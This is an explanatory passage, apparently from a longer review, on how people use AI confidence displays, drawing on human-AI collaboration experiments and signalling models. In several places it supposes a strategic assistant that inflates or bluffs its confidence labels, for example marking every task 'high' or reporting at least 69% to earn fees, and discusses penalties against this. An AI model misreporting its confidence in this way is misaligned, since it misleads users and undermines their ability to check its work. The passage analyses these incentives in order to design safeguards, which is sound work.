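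Learning to correct a real assistant would also take longer than the experiment suggests. In the experiment, the two sets of confidence figures barely overlapped, so their AUROC was above 0.99, while the language models in the previous section mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.8. With a real assistant, a user who does a task herself gets no feedback on what the assistant would have done. The experiment's display rule also never changed, whereas a strategic assistant could exaggerate more once users learned to discount its figures.

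### When people have evidence of their own

In the dot experiment, participants could rely only on the display. In most real tasks, people have to combine what the AI tells them with what they already know or can find out. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this with 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement was GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates and told participants so. Participants could also search the web, and said they had used outside sources for 64% of the statements. Their pay depended on a proper scoring rule.

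They classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. The figures are close because two differences nearly cancel out.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added useful information when the AI was unsure, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply following it. A Bayesian who understood both the AI's estimate and her own evidence could never do worse than the AI alone, because she would overrule it only when her evidence was strong enough. The participants must therefore have given the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own evidence.

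Participants who responded too weakly to the AI could have underrated it or overrated themselves. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing people's judgements with and without the AI's estimate. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a participant's own search turns up evidence favouring "false" by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 2 to 1 that the statement is true. If she treats her evidence as favouring "false" by 5 to 1, she arrives at odds of 4 to 5 and calls the statement false. Making the AI's display more trustworthy would not correct this mistake. Earlier research by Agarwal and others had instead attributed under-response to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may depend on the task.

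Participants in the first experiment were also overconfident. 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of participants' wrong classifications came from errors in updating their beliefs.

Confident estimates also reduced effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Spending less time is sensible if the display is accurate, and here it made people's own evidence only slightly less precise. The loss is larger in some settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people made better decisions with a less precise AI because they paid more attention. If an assistant bluffs, the drop in effort does extra harm, because people check least on the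 hard tasks it has marked "high".

### Who should decide, and with how much detail

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out how best to divide the statements between people and the AI. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how the designer chose what to reveal. Under that assumption, a single curve of people's accuracy at each probability is enough to predict the result of any policy that shows people calibrated estimates.

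People's accuracy is lowest when the AI's displayed estimate is in the middle of the range and rises towards both ends. The data fit a convex curve, which means that hiding information can't improve average accuracy. For example, if half of a set of statements have a 24% chance of being true and half have an 81% chance, people who see those figures get about 76% right. If they saw only the average of 52.5% for every statement, they would get about 63% right. The best policy therefore shows people the AI's exact estimate for every statement they judge. It gives them only the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, and the AI classifies the rest.

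| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI classifies the clear cases, people judge the rest and see its estimates | 75.1% |
| AI classifies the clear cases, people judge the rest without individual estimates | 74.8% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimates | 73.5% |
| AI classifies everything | 73.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 73.2% |
| People judge everything without individual estimates | 67.3% |

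Agarwal and colleagues then tested the five policies that involve people on new participants, who judged eight statements under each. All the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's estimates helped when they had to judge every statement, but added almost nothing when the AI had already decided the clear cases. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would give people far fewer statements than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

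The policy depends on honest estimates. An assistant that earned a fee for each case it classified would have a reason to report at least 69% even when its true estimate was lower, and the designer would need a penalty or a higher threshold to prevent this.

Three rounded estimates did almost as well as exact ones. This is encouraging for cheap talk, where an assistant with a moderate bias can credibly offer only a few labels. However, the experiment used the three intervals that gave the highest accuracy, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model the sender's incentives determine the intervals and make the top one the widest. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose deliberately choosing a few labels to help people whose biases prevent them from using exact figures well. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Hoong found that a signal with two values, which works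 as a recommendation, did better than full disclosure. In their setting, the AI already had all the information people had, so people's judgement could add less than it did in fact-checking.

A designer might instead exaggerate the display to make up for people's under-response. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports experiments in which people answered either/or questions, saw an AI's confidence in one of the answers, and could then revise their own. It concludes that an AI can lead to better decisions if its advice is closer to human notions of confidence, even if the advice is worse in itself. Suppose a user has no other information and gives a display half the weight it deserves, measured in log odds. She would take "90%" to mean 75%, and the designer would have to display 98.8% to make her believe 90%. But participants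 in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to discount an overconfident display within 50 trials. If users did the same, the designer would need to exaggerate further, like the biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's model.

### Uncertainty by word, step or answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others, so a single figure may hide where the problem is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared displays at three levels of detail. They had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could also search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

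- A bar showed the model's own estimate of the uncertainty of the whole answer.
- A diagram split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each.
- Red shading marked uncertain words. The model builds words from smaller pieces and assigns a probability to each piece. If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their geometric mean is 0.71, so the display gave the word an uncertainty of 29%.

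People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, although half of its answers were wrong. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the web and followed links less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

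The level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects, since the three displays also used different estimates and graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these displays because real systems differ in the same way. The shading in particular can mislead, because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is. A model can divide its probability between two equally correct synonyms, which makes both look uncertain, or give a high probability to a wrong drug name. Users may also take unshaded words as confirmed.

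The reduced checking matters more when the sender is strategic than it did with the model in this experiment. A user who stops checking because the display looks thorough also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal a bluff. An assistant can produce detailed uncertainty figures as easily as a single figure, so the detail isn't evidence of honesty.

### Uncertainty as a signal in repeated use

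Doula and colleagues argue that designers should plan for what users do with a display over time. They treat AI-assisted decisions as a repeated mechanism, in which the interface sets how the AI shows its uncertainty, what users can do in response, and what follows from each choice. In every round, the AI makes a recommendation with an uncertainty signal, and the user either accepts it or spends time or some other resource verifying it. The consequences then shape her policy for later rounds. In their view, uncertainty is a strategic signal because the user's policy responds to it. An uncertainty label with no consequences attached may have little effect on what she does.

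The aim is what they call near-separating reliance, in which users mostly accept confident recommendations and verify doubtful ones. The success rates from the delegation example can show what this requires. Suppose that verifying an answer costs the user 1 and always catches an error, while accepting a wrong answer costs her ℓ. She should verify if the chance of an error multiplied by ℓ is more than 1. To accept answers with a 90% chance of being right and verify those with a 40% chance, she needs

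0.1ℓ ≤ 1 ≤ 0.6ℓ,

so ℓ has to be between about 1.67 and 10. Below that range she accepts everything, and above it she verifies everything. In both cases her response is the same whatever the display shows.

Feedback and scoring can bring a user into this range. If accepting a wrong answer lowers her payoff by 5 but she notices only one error in ten, she will behave as if it lowered her payoff by only 0.5 and accept everything. Feedback after each item lets her see every error, and a score gives her an immediate reason to care about them. Doula and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot study with 180 participants. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, adding feedback on each item and a scoring rule for the user increased verification and roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

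That effect is large, but it doesn't by itself show near-separating reliance. People who verified every answer would also stop accepting wrong ones without checking, and they would waste time checking confident answers that were right. The proposal works as intended only if people verify doubtful answers much more often than confident ones.

Near-separating reliance also differs from a separating equilibrium, in which each type of sender has its own reason to choose a different label. In the pilot, the AI's display rule was fixed and the incentives applied to the user, so the separation was in her responses to the labels. The limits of 1.67 and 10 match those for the fine that keeps the assistant honest in the delegation example, because both calculations use the same failure rates, but here the user bears the loss.

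If a user accepts confident answers and verifies doubtful ones, an assistant that benefits from acceptance has a reason to display "high" every time. If half the tasks are hard, 35% of the answers marked "high" will then be wrong. With ℓ = 5, her expected loss from accepting one is 1.75, so she will verify everything once she notices the change. Her score protects her from the bluffing, but restoring the information she has lost would require a penalty on the assistant as well.

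The feedback in this proposal could help enforce such a penalty. Users learn after every item whether the AI was right, while the user in the Confidence Game finds out only if she delegates. If every answer is eventually marked, an assistant can't protect its record by keeping users away from hard tasks.

### The Bayesian user as a benchmark

Most of the models of signalling and persuasion assume a Bayesian receiver who knows the sender's strategy. The people in these experiments at first took the AI's displayed confidence literally, needed dozens of rounds of feedback to correct for this, and gave their own evidence too much weight. The models' predictions are therefore least reliable when they depend on the receiver's exact beliefs.

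Under the display rule that maximises delegation, a Bayesian user who sees a task marked "high" believes there is exactly a 60% chance that it is easy, just enough for her to delegate. A user who gave the display half its proper weight would reach only 55% and do every task herself. To persuade her, the company would have to mark 44% of hard tasks "high" instead of 67%. She would then average 6.33 per task, compared with 6 for the Bayesian user, because the company would have to give her more information. The company could give less information to a user who takes labels at face value, since she would delegate even if it marked every task "high".

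The assumption is well justified, however, if the purpose is to measure a display's value rather than predict behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same signals, knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. No one with only that information can do better on average. If even this decision-maker gains little from a display, training users won't help much, and the display has to change.

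The framework also separates two reasons why people fall short. It measures how often they follow the AI when it disagrees with them, then compares their results with those of a rational decision-maker who must follow it equally often but can choose the best cases. In the delegation example, suppose five of ten tasks carry an honest "high" label and five an honest "low" one, and a user delegates four of each. She averages 5.6 per task. A rational user who had to delegate eight tasks would choose all five marked "high" and three marked "low", and average 6.1. A rational user who could delegate as many as she liked would average 7. Of the first user's total loss of 1.4, 0.9 comes from delegating too often and 0.5 from choosing the wrong tasks.

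Agarwal and colleagues use the same kind of benchmark. Their evidence that people under-respond is that those people did worse than a Bayesian could have.

The defence is weaker for predictions about the sender. In equilibrium, an assistant chooses its display according to how users will respond, so if real users respond differently, its best display changes too. Bluffing benefits the assistant as long as enough people take the label literally. A company that trains its assistant on real users' reactions will adapt it to those users, including their mistakes.
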